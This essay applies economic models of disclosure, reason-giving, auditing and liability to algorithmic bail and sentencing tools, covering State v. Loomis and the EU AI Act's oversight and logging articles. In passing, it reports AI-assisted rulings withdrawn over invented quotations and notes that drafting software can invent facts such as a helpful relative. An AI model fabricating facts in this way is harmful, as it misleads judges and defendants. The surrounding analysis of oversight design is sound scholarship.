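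This can fail when the audience doesn't know whether a silent party has anything to reveal, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. If it never failed, a law requiring vendors to publish their accuracy would add nothing. Suppose half of all vendors have never tested their tools, which are right 75% of the time on average. Vendors whose tools tested at 60% or 70% can then stay silent and be mistaken for vendors that never tested. A court that understands this should expect about 72% accuracy from a silent vendor, so only the two best vendors gain from publishing.

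Uncertainty about whether someone has evidence doesn't always lead them to withhold it. In Gao and Lu's *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure* (2024), an investor who takes a position in a firm's stock before deciding what to reveal always discloses the first evidence they find, even though the market doesn't know whether they have any. But the vendor of a court tool has no such position to profit from.

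To solve Dye's problem, a law has to require vendors to run tests as well as publish the results. A law that only made them publish whatever results they had might make the problem worse, because a vendor that expected a bad result would have a reason not to test.

Buyers may also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested a simple disclosure game in the laboratory. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders' beliefs about receivers' reactions were accurate on average. In the example, if a court always assumes 75% for a silent vendor, the two worst vendors stay silent. A county that buys a bail tool once in ten years gets little feedback that might make it more suspicious.

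Good publicity can lead vendors to disclose less. *When Public Signals Backfire*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, combines a model of partly naive receivers with a laboratory experiment. Senders disclosed less when the public signal was more favorable, and receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without it. If a favorable review of bail tools in general raised the court's guess about silent vendors to 85%, the 80% vendor would stop publishing too. A badge for meeting a low official standard could have the same effect.

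Unraveling also requires the vendor to know what buyers want. Every court prefers an accurate tool, but some want a strict cut-off and others a lenient one. CLS Blue Sky Blog gives uncertainty about the audience's preferences as another reason for silence. A vendor may stay vague about its cut-off to avoid putting off either group.

A disclosure mandate adds little when experienced buyers know that every vendor has comparable test results. It adds most when vendors have not tested or when buyers are inexperienced. It also matters when the person who needs the information is not the buyer, such as a defendant, who can't punish a silent vendor by choosing another tool.

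### Would defendants game the tool?

Agencies and vendors often object that people who know how a tool works will cheat it. Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), argue that this happens less often than the objection suggests. Harmful gaming requires four conditions:

1. The tool relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the court wants to know.
2. The defendant can change that stand-in.
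3. The change is worth its cost to the defendant.
4. It makes the defendant look safer without making them safer.

Most items on bail checklists fail the second condition, because a defendant can't undo a conviction or a missed court date. Defendants also can't change what the designer chose to predict, so a court can safely reveal that a tool predicts arrests rather than crimes, which is one of the most important things to know about it. If a tool combines many inputs in complicated ways, a defendant would have to know how they interact and change several of them together to get a better score.

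A relative in court is easier to arrange. Suppose the court announces that it treats a relative's presence as a sign of lower risk. Among defendants with a "detain" recommendation, this sign justifies release only if no more than about 27% of those who would commit misconduct bring a relative. The share is 20% in the running example, so a little gaming would make the sign useless and raise the total loss from 376 to 400. But harmless defendants may also respond to the announcement, and if all of them brought a relative, the limit would rise to 44%. And if the relatives do drive defendants to court, the announcement reduces misconduct, so the fourth condition fails.

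Cofone and Strandburg also argue that fooling a tool can correct its mistakes. In their example, a tool predicts whether someone will be arrested for any reason, and a person who would never be violent but is likely to be arrested over drugs hides an addiction from it. This is a weak argument for disclosure in court, because violent people can hide an addiction too.

A better argument is that disclosure lets the defense check the score. Green notes that people affected by automated decisions often get no notice and no real opportunity to inspect or challenge them. Yet a defendant can easily see that a missed court date on the record is someone else's. In the inspection game, the supplier took care if someone caught more than 30% of its careless work. The defense could catch it even if the judge never checked. But defendants have no reason to report mistakes in their favor. If half of the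 mistakes favor the defendant, the defense would have to catch over 60% of the others.

### What secrecy can hide

Even where gaming is possible, an agency that warns about it may have other motives for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat the people who build and use these tools as agents of the public, with interests of their own. Secrecy can keep people from gaming a good tool, but it can also hide that the agency bought a bad one.

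They are similarly skeptical of trade secrecy. Its main justification is that inventors need time to recover their costs before others copy their work. If a county pays for a custom tool, the price already covers those costs. The argument is stronger for a standard product that a vendor sells to many courts. Even then, competitors can usually take a product apart or invent it independently, which limits how long a secret lasts, but they have much less to work with when a single agency runs the tool out of sight.

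Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with the error profile, which gives the rate of each type of mistake, overall and for each group. Publishing it doesn't help anyone cheat or copy the tool. If the profile looks bad, the agency has to justify it or disclose more. Sensitive details could go to an auditor, a regulator or the other side's lawyers under a protective order, although these intermediaries may have interests of their own.

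The profile would expose the slanted tool from the persuasion example without anyone needing to see the code. The honest version wrongly flags 160 of 800 harmless defendants and misses 80 of the 200 who would commit misconduct, while the slanted version wrongly flags 480 and misses 40.

Cofone and Strandburg treat lopsided errors as a warning sign, but the honest tool's errors lean against defendants by count and in their favor by rate. It makes twice as many mistakes against defendants as in their favor, yet it is wrong about 20% of harmless defendants and 40% of the others. A disclosure rule should therefore require both error counts and error rates.

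Comparing groups is even harder. An overall error rate of 10% can hide a rate of 3% for one group and 35% for another, which is a good reason to publish the rates separately. But unequal rates don't prove that a tool is biased. Suppose people flagged "detain" pose a 43% risk in both groups and people not flagged pose an 11% risk, but the tool flags 40% of one group and 20% of the other. It then flags 30% of the harmless people in the first group and 14% in the second. The profile is therefore better used as a reason to ask questions than as a verdict, and Cofone and Strandburg let the agency rebut the suspicion.

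For bail, the full error profile also depends on what detained defendants would have done. Cofone and Strandburg think an agency that can't produce an error profile has failed a minimum standard. That standard is too harsh if it requires exact figures, which no bail court has. The agency can still publish how often the tool flags each group and how often flagged defendants commit misconduct when judges release them. It can estimate the rest by comparing strict and lenient judges, as Angelova and colleagues did.

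### The warning in *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The charges followed a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. The report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge referred to the scores and imposed six years in prison and five of extended supervision. Neither the judge nor Loomis knew how COMPAS calculated the scores, because its developer treated the method as a trade secret.

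In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that this did not violate due process. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the data, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge was free to disagree with the scores. It barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required five written warnings to accompany COMPAS scores. The warnings cover the secrecy of the method, the reliance on data about groups, the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin, questions about bias against minority offenders, and the tool's original purpose, which was to help the corrections department after sentencing.

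The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *State v. Loomis*, predicts that the warnings will not work, because they tell judges to be skeptical without telling them how skeptical. In the bail example, the judge should stop following a "detain" recommendation only if the tool wrongly flags at least 360 of the 800 harmless defendants, instead of 160. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" still doesn't know whether the true number is nearer 200 or 400. The warning also appears in every report, so it can't help the judge tell a good score from a bad one.

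Much of the argument in the case was about the tool's secret method, but the most useful missing information was how accurate the tool was in Wisconsin, where nobody had validated it. The court could have required error rates for Wisconsin defendants and left the method confidential. Loomis would still have had a complaint, because someone who doesn't know how much each answer counts can't tell which mistakes are worth contesting. Revealing the weights for items such as past convictions would have created little risk of gaming.

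Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted sentencing courts to put the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also criticized the majority for refusing to let the developer file a brief, writing that "the court needed all the help it could get".

### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act would give a court much of what the Loomis warnings lacked. It requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, how to interpret its output and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Like Article 14, it will apply to court tools from December 2027. It doesn't expressly require providers to disclose how they weighed wrongful detentions against wrongful releases when they set a cut-off. The instructions go to the deployer, the institution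 that uses the system, so the court administration would have to pass them on to judges. Article 13 gives the defense no right to see them.

Defendants have to rely on Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which lets people demand a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make exceptions.

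This right could support an appeal, but it applies only after the court has decided. A defendant who then learns that the score included someone else's missed court date has already gone to jail. The article also doesn't mention error rates. A judge who followed a recommendation out of fear of blame is unlikely to say so when explaining the system's role. To let the defense correct mistakes in time, a rule would have to give it the inputs and the score before the hearing.

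### Should courts publish override rates?

Judges may decide differently when they know that others can see their decisions. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) models an expert who wants to appear competent but doesn't know whether they are. The paper distinguishes between revealing what the expert did and revealing the outcome.

Prat's main example can be applied to overrides. In this version, judges face cases in which the tool is as likely to be wrong as right, and half of the judges are able. Able judges always notice when the tool is wrong but can only guess when it is right. The others always guess. If all of them act on their own reading, they are right in 5/8 of cases.

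If the public sees only whether each decision was right, judges look most able by being right as often as possible, so every judge has a reason to act on their own reading. Suppose the court also publishes overrides, and the public still expects judges to act this way. When the tool was wrong, a judge who overrode it has a 2/3 probability of being able, and a judge who followed it is certainly not able. When the tool was right, the probability is 1/2 either way. Overriding can therefore help a judge's reputation and never hurts it, so judges have a reason to override even when they think the tool is right, and acting on their own reading is no longer an equilibrium. Prat shows that judges then all behave the same way whatever they see. They are right only half the time, and the public learns nothing about who is able.

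If able judges stood out by recognizing when the tool was right, weaker judges would instead imitate them by following it. In Prat's model, publishing overrides does no harm if able judges are good enough at recognizing both correct and incorrect recommendations. In the example, they would have to recognize a correct recommendation at least 75% of the time. Publication would then help the public tell able judges from weaker ones.

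Prat also finds that revealing decisions is safer when people are more likely to see the consequences, because only the risk of a visible failure deters conformity. In bail court, only releases carry that risk, so it does not deter a judge who conforms by detaining people.

Courts can't conceal bail decisions made in public hearings, but they can choose which statistics to publish. Override rates for the whole court would show how judges use the tool without giving any one judge a target to meet. Courts should publish figures for individual judges only after the outcomes are known. Prat cites Sweden, where citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the authorities have implemented it. Courts also need to account for release rates when they report outcomes, since a judge who releases only the safest defendants will have few failures.

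Prat's expert cares only about reputation, so the model probably exaggerates what would happen with judges who also care about getting cases right. As evidence, Prat cites American pension funds, which did worse than mutual funds even though pension fund investors watched their managers more closely. This fits the theory but has other possible explanations.

### Judges who use AI themselves

Judges can also consult general AI tools that the court never bought. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, one federal magistrate judge keeps an AI model open all day to search case records, and another federal judge uses AI to draft questions for hearings. Both judges avoid using AI for decisions such as bail. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out errors such as invented quotations.

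The disclosure rules that the institute describes cover lawyers' filings. The Northern District of Texas requires a statement on the first page of any filing prepared with AI, while New York's court system discourages such requirements. Rules for judges tend to be looser. Under 2025 guidance, judges in England and Wales don't generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. Under California's Standard 10.80, in force since September 2025, judges should consider whether to disclose that they used generative AI to create content for the public.

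If judges can choose whether to disclose their use of AI, few probably will, for the reason Dye gives. Nobody knows whether a silent judge used AI, while a judge who admits it invites suspicion and can't prove they used it carefully. A mandatory rule would work better if it focused on uses that could affect the result. Correcting grammar with AI gives the parties nothing to contest, but a judge who asks an assistant for a second estimate of the defendant's risk has added evidence to the case. The defense needs to know what the judge told the assistant and what the assistant returned.

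## When written reasons and logs improve decisions

A judge who has to write down reasons may think harder about a case, or may choose whichever decision takes less writing. The effect depends on which decisions require reasons, what the reasons must contain and who reads them.

Suppose the algorithm recommends detaining a man because of a missed court date that belongs to another man with the same name. The supplier's technical file, which describes how the supplier built and tested the tool, could show how often the tool mixes up records. An automatic log could show that the tool used this record in this case, and the judge's written reasons could show whether the judge noticed the mistake.

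A technical file gives the supplier a reason to test the tool before selling it, but changes nothing for the judge at the hearing. A log makes errors easier to trace, so someone is more likely to catch a careless supplier or a judge who never opens the file. Writing reasons takes the judge's time, so a rule about written reasons can change the decision.

### Reasons for overrides or for every decision

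Suppose first that only overrides require reasons, and that writing them is a loss of 0.2 to the judge, on the scale where a wrongful detention is a loss of 1 and a wrongful release a loss of 3. After a "detain" recommendation, releasing a defendant with risk *p* has an expected loss of 3*p* + 0.2, and detaining has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. The two are equal at 20%, so the judge releases only up to that risk, instead of up to 25% as when no reasons are required. After a "release" recommendation, detaining requires reasons, so the judge detains only above 30%.

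If every decision requires reasons, the 0.2 appears on both sides and cancels out. The threshold stays at 25%, but the judge has to write reasons in every case. The table uses the running example, in which the judge sees the recommendation and whether a relative is in court.

| Decisions that require reasons | Threshold after "detain" | Threshold after "release" | Writing cost per 1,000 defendants |
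|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Overrides | 20% | 30% | 24 |
| All | 25% | 25% | 200 |
| Detentions | 30% | 30% | 32 |

The defendant whose brother came to court has a 20% risk. Overriding the recommendation to detain this defendant reduces the expected loss by 0.2. Writing reasons imposes an equal burden, so if the form took slightly longer, the judge would detain the defendant. There are 120 such defendants in every 1,000, and the burden of writing reasons for all of them equals the total benefit of the overrides.

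The distortion adds at most 0.2 to society's loss in any one case, because a judge who could reduce the loss by more than that by overriding will write the reasons. But it always favors the algorithm's recommendation, whatever that recommendation is.

Requiring reasons for every decision removes this bias, but the writing adds a burden of 200 units, more than half of the 376 units lost through wrong decisions. The rule makes sense if writing greatly improves the decisions or if the form is very short. A form that takes 0.02 units per decision would reduce the total burden to 20 units. Requiring reasons only for detentions, whatever the algorithm recommended, also avoids favoring the algorithm and takes less writing, but it makes judges more lenient than they would otherwise be.

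Kentucky's 2011 law required judges to give a reason only when they overrode the recommendation. Giving a reason as short as "flight risk" takes almost no effort, so the rule probably did little to discourage overrides. Still, Albright's estimate of the recommendation's effect may include a small effect from having to give a reason, since the requirement applied to the same recommendation.

### When a burden on overrides pays

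A court might want to make overriding harder where many overrides are mistakes, as they seem to have been in the city Angelova and colleagues studied.

Suppose a judge advised to detain believes that the defendant's risk is only 15%. If she is right, release has an expected loss of 0.45 and detention 0.85, so blocking her override raises the expected loss by 0.40. If the true risk is 30%, release has an expected loss of 0.90 and detention 0.70, so blocking the override lowers the expected loss by 0.20. Because a sound override prevents twice as much loss as a mistaken one adds, blocking such overrides lowers expected loss only if fewer than one third of them are sound, ignoring the effort of writing reasons.

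Blocking them would also take a large burden. This judge expects to save 0.40, so she will override unless the burden of writing reasons exceeds that. A small burden is easier to defend. A burden of 0.2 stops only judges who believe the risk is between 20% and 25%. If the believed risk is 22%, a sound override saves 0.12. If the true risk in the mistaken ones is 30%, blocking these overrides is worthwhile as long as fewer than 62.5% of them are sound.

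Both calculations treat a judge's confidence as a rough guide to whether the judge is right, but it may be a poor one. A judge who trusts firm handshakes can be very sure of a worthless prediction. A flat burden will let that judge proceed while stopping a more careful colleague who has found a real but modest reason for release.

### What an expensive explanation reveals

A better rule would make sound overrides easy and unsound ones difficult. *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review* (Stephenson, 2006) explains how requiring reasons might do this, starting with a simpler case in which the reasons themselves are useless.

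In "hard look" review, American courts examine how well a government agency has explained a regulation. Stephenson argues that this review can inform a court even if, as critics object, judges cannot follow the science and lawyers often write the explanation after the agency has decided. An elaborate explanation takes staff and money, which an agency will spend only on a regulation it values. If the court and the agency want broadly similar things, the court can infer something about the regulation's benefits from the expense.

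In Stephenson's example, a safety regulation will save between 0 and 20 lives, with every number equally likely. The agency knows the number and wants the regulation if it saves at least 12 lives, while the court wants it only if it saves at least 18. If the agency regulates, the court can infer only that the number is between 12 and 20, or 16 on average, which is too low. But if the agency also puts as much effort into its explanation as it would spend to save four lives, the court can infer that the number is at least 16. The average is then 18, so the court upholds the regulation even if it doesn't understand the explanation.

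The same argument works for bail. Suppose an appeal court weighs a wrongful release nine times as heavily as a wrongful detention, so it wants to detain everyone with a risk above 10%. The hearing judge knows each defendant's risk, and all risk levels are equally likely. If overriding takes no effort, a release against a "detain" recommendation shows only that the defendant's risk is 25% or less. The average risk among those released this way is 12.5%, so the appeal court reverses every override. If the judge must write reasons for an override, and the effort lowers the judge's utility by 0.2, the judge overrides only for risks up to 20%. The average risk then falls to 10%, and the appeal court can let the overrides stand. Requiring written reasons helps defendants here, because without them nobody would be released against the algorithm's recommendation.

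If the appeal court were trusting, the only effect of the same requirement would be to keep people with risks between 20% and 25% in jail. The signal also reflects how much the judge values the override, which may include its benefit to the judge's reputation, so a judge who overrides to look independent will also make the effort to write reasons.

Stephenson offers this as a hypothesis and does not test it. Judges do not describe their work this way, although they sometimes praise the volume of an agency's work. In a nuclear power case, for example, the US Supreme Court remarked that the "sheer volume of proceedings before the Commission is impressive".

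### When true reasons are cheaper

Knowing how strongly a judge believes something doesn't help much if the belief is wrong. Stephenson therefore extends the model to agencies that may not know what their regulation will do. An ignorant agency can still write an impressive explanation, but it has to work harder than an informed one to hide the gaps in its knowledge. Stephenson calls this extra effort an "ignorance tax".

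This can work better than a flat burden, as an example with two bail judges shows. Both have received a recommendation to detain. The first knows that the defendant's brother will drive the defendant to court, correctly puts the risk at 20% and expects an override to save 0.2. The second has noticed only the defendant's firm handshake and believes the risk is 15%, although the actual risk is still 43%. The second judge expects an override to save 0.40, twice as much as the first, so any flat burden large enough to deter the second judge from overriding will also deter the first.

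Now suppose the court requires a specific, checkable fact that the algorithm did not use. The first judge writes down the brother's name and telephone number, an effort that counts as a loss of 0.05. The second has to search for a fact or build a convincing case without one, which counts as a loss of 0.5, so only the first judge overrides. Stopping the second judge avoids an expected loss of 0.71, because releasing a defendant with a 43% risk is a much worse mistake than either judge realizes.

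A requirement like this also changes what a court can infer from a decision. In another of Stephenson's examples, an agency has a 50% chance of knowing how many lives a regulation will save. If it knows, it regulates 60% of the time, and if it doesn't know, it always regulates. A decision to regulate therefore lowers the chance that the agency was informed to 37.5%. If the agency also spends slightly more on its explanation than an uninformed agency could hope to gain, the court can be certain that it was informed. Similarly, if a judge overrides almost every recommendation, an override is weak evidence that the judge was informed unless the judge has to support it.

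However, longer reasons are not necessarily better. Stephenson finds that when uninformed agencies would also regulate, agencies that are more likely to be informed can satisfy a court with less elaborate explanations. A chief judge who graded colleagues by the length of their reasons could therefore reward those who are less likely to be informed.

### When software writes the reasons

Standard phrases make invented reasons as easy to write as true ones. If "strong family support" is always acceptable, the judge with the handshake can write it as quickly as the judge with the brother. An AI system that drafts fluent reasons for any decision has the same effect on longer documents. If writing reasons reduces each judge's payoff by 0.01, both judges override.

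Stephenson's model suggests that when an agency gets better at producing explanations, courts notice and expect more, so the agency gains nothing in the long run. But this depends on the extra material still taking a lot of work to produce. If software cuts the work needed for each page by 99%, a court would have to demand a hundred times as many pages to get the same signal, and it could not tell whether those pages took real work or a machine wrote them in a minute.

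It is better to require written reasons to include facts that a court officer can check, because drafting software can invent facts. If an AI system invents a brother who is willing to help, for example, the officer can find out by trying to telephone him. The officer does not have to call every time, because a modest chance of a call is enough to deter a judge who has a lot to lose from an invented fact.

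Easier drafting could also help by reducing the cost of giving reasons for all 1,000 decisions from 200 to 10, which would make the even-handed rule practical. The defense would then have a statement to challenge in every case, but the statement's existence would not prove that the judge thought about the case.

### Which reasons make a judge check

The examples so far assume that the judge already knows something. In Stephenson (2007), *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise*, the agency first decides how hard to investigate. The main result is that the agency investigates more when the choice it would make if it learned nothing becomes more burdensome, and less when any other choice does. This is because information is useful only if it can change a decision, and it is less useful when changing the decision is more burdensome.

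A judge who receives a "detain" recommendation and checks nothing will follow it. The table shows how much that judge gains from checking whether a relative is in court, before subtracting the effort of checking. The effort of writing reasons is again 0.2.

| Decisions that require reasons | Value of checking, per "detain" case |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09 |
| Overrides | 0 |
| All | 0.09 |
| Those that follow the recommendation | 0.17 |

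If judges must give reasons only when they override the algorithm, a judge has no incentive to check whether a relative is there, because acting on the relative's presence would gain the judge nothing. A rule that lawmakers intended to make judges careful about departing from the algorithm would stop them from finding out when they should depart from it.

Requiring reasons from judges who follow the recommendation has the opposite effect. It nearly doubles the value of checking, so a judge with a checking cost of 0.12 who would otherwise approve the recommendation without checking now checks. The value of checking keeps rising with the cost of giving reasons until that cost reaches about 0.71, when a judge who hasn't checked is indifferent between release and detention.

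The rule introduces a distortion of its own, because a judge can now avoid writing reasons by overriding the recommendation. After "detain", the judge releases up to 30%. Stephenson shows that an overseer must balance the two effects. Even an overseer who agrees with the agency about policy may want to make the agency's default choice more burdensome, because the overseer shares the benefits of better information while the agency does most of the work to get it. The model is about agencies, and nobody has tested it on bail judges, but the incentive it describes applies to anyone who can approve a recommendation without reading it.

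If this rule were badly written, a judge could satisfy it by writing "I agree with the assessment." A short question with a checkable answer would be harder to evade. For example, a judge who follows a "detain" recommendation could have to state on the form which source record they opened and whether anyone came to court for the defendant.

### Rewarding work that survives review

Records can also make the people who prepare a case more careful. Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, studies an analyst whose report goes to a series of reviewers. More effort by the analyst makes the report more likely to be right, but nobody else can see it. The organization can reward the analyst if the final decision turns out to be correct, or if that decision agrees with the original report.

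Suppose a court officer's recommendations to a judge are right in 90% of cases with careful work and 80% without it. Review leaves a correct recommendation in place with probability *S* and corrects a wrong one with probability *R*. By Ye's formulas, careful work raises the chance of a correct final decision by 0.1 × (*S* − *R*), and the chance that the final decision agrees with the recommendation by 0.1 × (*S* + *R* − 1).

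| What review does | Extra chance of a correct decision from care | Extra chance of agreement from care |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 points | 0 points |
| Keeps 95% of correct recommendations, repairs 30% of wrong ones | 6.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Keeps 95% of correct recommendations, repairs 70% of wrong ones | 2.5 points | 6.5 points |

Rewarding the officer for agreement with the judge gives no reason to take care if the judge approves everything, because the officer's record will be perfect either way. If the judge usually corrects mistakes, agreement is a good sign that the officer's work was sound, while a correct final decision is a weak one, because the judge would have fixed most errors anyway. As long as care improves both agreement and the accuracy of final decisions, agreement is the better measure to reward when review corrects at least half of all mistakes.

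Adding reviewers strengthens the pattern. In Ye's numerical example, the first report is right 65% of the time with effort and 55% without it, and each reviewer sees only the previous decision and some fresh evidence. After one reviewer, effort still adds 5.7 points to the chance of a correct decision and only 1.8 to the chance of agreement. After five reviewers, it adds 1.6 points to the chance of a correct decision and 3.9 to the chance of agreement.

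A bail court never learns whether detaining a defendant was correct, so agreement between the officer's recommendation and the judge's decision may be the only measure available. To use it, the court has to keep both, which it can't do if its case system overwrites the officer's first entry with the judge's order. A judge's reversal rate on appeal also measures agreement. If the appeal court affirms nearly every bail ruling, a low reversal rate is almost no evidence of how carefully the judge works.

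In Ye's model, reviewers care only about getting the answer right. If the court also rewarded judges for agreeing with officers, judges would stop correcting mistakes and the measure would lose its value. This is another reason not to set agreement targets for judges.

### Which decisions to audit

A court that cannot review every decision may choose to audit overrides because they are few and easy to find. If the time and trouble of an audit count as a loss of 0.2 to the judge, auditing every override has the same effect as requiring reasons for every override, moving the threshold to 20% after "detain" and 30% after "release". A judge can also avoid all audits by following every recommendation.

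In the running example, a judge who uses both the recommendation and the information about relatives overrides 120 times per 1,000 defendants. With the same number of audits, the court could instead examine a random 12% of all decisions. Each decision then has an expected audit cost of 0.024 whatever the judge decides, so the threshold stays at 25%.

Reviewing a random sample of files can also catch a judge who signs every recommendation. For every 1,000 defendants, that judge detains 120 who had a relative in court and whom a careful judge would have released. A random sample of 20 files has a 92% chance of including at least one of these cases, and a reviewer can identify it if the hearing record notes who attended.

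One such file proves little, since the judge may have had another good reason to detain, but detaining all 120 defendants would be much stronger evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, similarly argue that automation bias is hard to prove in any single decision, partly because the correct decision is often unknown, but that a track record may reveal it.

The weakness of random sampling is that it finds few bad overrides. If 40 of a judge's 120 overrides were mistakes, auditing every override would cover all 40, while a 12% sample would include about five. The court can combine the two approaches by auditing 30% of overrides and 10% of everything else. That takes 124 audits and covers about 12 of the 40 mistakes. Overriding raises the chance of an audit by 20 percentage points, at an expected cost of 0.04, which moves the thresholds only to 24% and 26%. (Anyone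 who calculates the court's overall error rate from this sample has to correct for the extra overrides.)

Auditing only a sample of cases weakens rewards and penalties. In Ye's model, if the court audits a tenth of an analyst's cases and learns nothing about the rest, the strongest incentive it can give for careful work is a tenth of what it would be if it audited every case. An audit that covers few cases therefore needs larger rewards or penalties, which may be hard to impose on judges without threatening their independence.

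The worst choice is to review the log only after a released defendant absconds. If the resulting inquiry lowers the judge's payoff by 1, the release threshold falls from 25% to 20%, whatever the algorithm recommended. Auditors never review wrongful detentions, so the log makes judges more reluctant to release defendants without protecting those wrongly detained. If the log can also be used as evidence of negligence, judges may become even more reluctant.

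### What the AI Act makes courts record

The European Union's AI Act covers both technical documentation and logs. According to its preamble, as reproduced on Springlex (2024), the technical documentation should describe a system's capabilities, limitations and data, and how the supplier trained, tested and validated the system. The supplier should keep the documentation up to date throughout the system's life.

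The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. No such list applies to a bail tool, so its log could contain the input data, the score and the time but not whether the judge followed the recommendation.

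*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on logging how people work with AI, argues that current logs typically record what the system did, although many serious failures come from how people divided the work, used their power to intervene or tried to correct a mistake. For a bail court, the most useful additions to the log would be the judge's decision, the source records the judge opened and the original recommendation if anyone later changed it. How long a judge spends on a page is less useful, because the judge can leave it open while doing something else.

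An institution that uses a high-risk system must keep the system's logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The full wording, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, limits this duty to logs the institution controls and lets other laws set a different period. A court whose vendor stores the logs should therefore secure access to them in the contract. Six months is long enough to review the case of one defendant whose trial is two months away, but it may be too short to find a pattern in a small court or to compare a judge's decisions before and after the tool changes.

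Neither article requires judges to write reasons, so the Act avoids the bias created by requiring reasons only for overrides. But it also doesn't require judges who follow a recommendation to explain what they checked. National procedural law can add that requirement, and should apply it whether judges follow the recommendation or override it.

The Act's division of duties leaves another gap. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider has to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the institution controls causes of that bias such as workload and the working environment. Even if the technical file contains an excellent warning about automation bias, a judge who has three minutes per case may not have time to act on it.

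An inspector who sees only the paperwork could easily approve this arrangement. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn that a checklist can confirm that training took place or that a stop button exists without showing that oversight works. They also warn about audits that rely on explanations written afterwards, because in hindsight almost any arrangement can look like the best possible.

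As an alternative, they propose testing whether overseers detect and correctly override bad outputs. A court could do this with old or invented cases, so no defendant is at risk. It could add other people's missed court dates to some files, give judges the same few minutes they have at a real hearing, and count how many of the errors they catch. The test would be expensive to design, and judges who know about it may check the files more carefully than usual. But the court would know the right answer in every case, including those where the judge ordered detention.

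## Who should bear the loss from a bad recommendation

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, can partly replace disclosure and documentation rules. A supplier that must compensate everyone jailed because its tool matched them to another person's record has a reason to match records properly, even if no law requires it to test the tool or publish error rates. But the jailed person has to prove the mismatch, and may need the supplier's technical file and the court's log to do so.

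### A manufacturer, a user and a victim

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, study how to divide the loss from a bad decision between the manufacturer of an advisory algorithm and its user. The harm falls on a third party who cannot prevent it.

Suppose a private company supervises people on probation and can remove their ankle monitors. Keeping a monitor on is the safe choice. An algorithm predicts whether the person would offend without it. The company can also put effort into finding out whether removal would do any good, for instance because the monitor is keeping the person out of a job. An offense does 10 units of harm to a victim. Removing the monitor of someone who would not offend is worth 9 units if it was holding them back and nothing if it wasn't. Half of the people would offend without a monitor, and the monitor is holding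 back half of the rest.

Play runs in five steps:

1. The legislature sets α, the share of the loss that the user bears. The manufacturer bears the rest.
2. The manufacturer chooses the tool's accuracy, *q*, and its price.
3. The user decides whether to buy the tool and, after buying it, sees a prediction.
4. If the prediction is favorable, the user chooses an effort *e*, which is the chance of finding out whether removal would do any good.
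5. The user removes the monitor unless the prediction is unfavorable or the user has learned that removal is pointless.

Obidzinski and Oytana impose the last rule rather than deriving it, and some users could do better with a different one. Liability in their model also covers the benefit lost when the user wrongly chooses the safe option, which few real liability rules cover.

Effort prevents harm when the prediction is wrong and removal is pointless. The user therefore keeps thinking until a little more effort costs as much as the liability it saves, which is α × (1 − *q*) × ½ × 10.

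### Why a well-informed user should pay for everything

If the user bears the whole loss and knows how accurate the tool is, they weigh all of the victim's harm when deciding how hard to think. A more accurate tool also reduces the user's liability, so they will pay more for it. Because the manufacturer is a monopolist, it can raise the price by the full amount of that saving.

Suppose accuracy *q* costs the manufacturer 10(*q* − ½)² per case, and effort *e* costs the user *e*². The manufacturer then chooses an accuracy of 80%, where one more percentage point would save 0.06 and cost 0.06. The user finds out half the time whether removal would do any good. This combination of accuracy and effort minimizes total cost. The manufacturer never pays victims, but it considers the harm to them because that harm affects the price.

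### When the user trusts the tool too much

A user who overestimates the tool's accuracy expects fewer errors and thinks too little. The manufacturer also earns money from perceived accuracy, which may rise slower or faster than real accuracy.

The table gives a worked example of each. A user who sees only half of the tool's errors believes that a 65% accurate tool is 83% accurate. This user undervalues improvements, so the manufacturer makes too few. A user who exaggerates the tool's advantage over a coin toss by 15% believes that a 90% accurate tool is 96% accurate. This user overvalues improvements, so the manufacturer makes too many.

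| User's belief about accuracy | Who bears the loss | Accuracy | Chance that the user learns whether removal helps | Total cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | User | 80% | 50% | 2.23 |
| Correct | Half each | 82% | 22% | 2.25 |
| Sees half of the errors | User | 65% | 43% | 2.46 |
| Sees half of the errors | Half each | 75% | 16% | 2.36 |
| Exaggerates the advantage by 15% | User | 90% | 9% | 2.31 |
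| Exaggerates the advantage by 15% | Half each | 86% | 10% | 2.28 |

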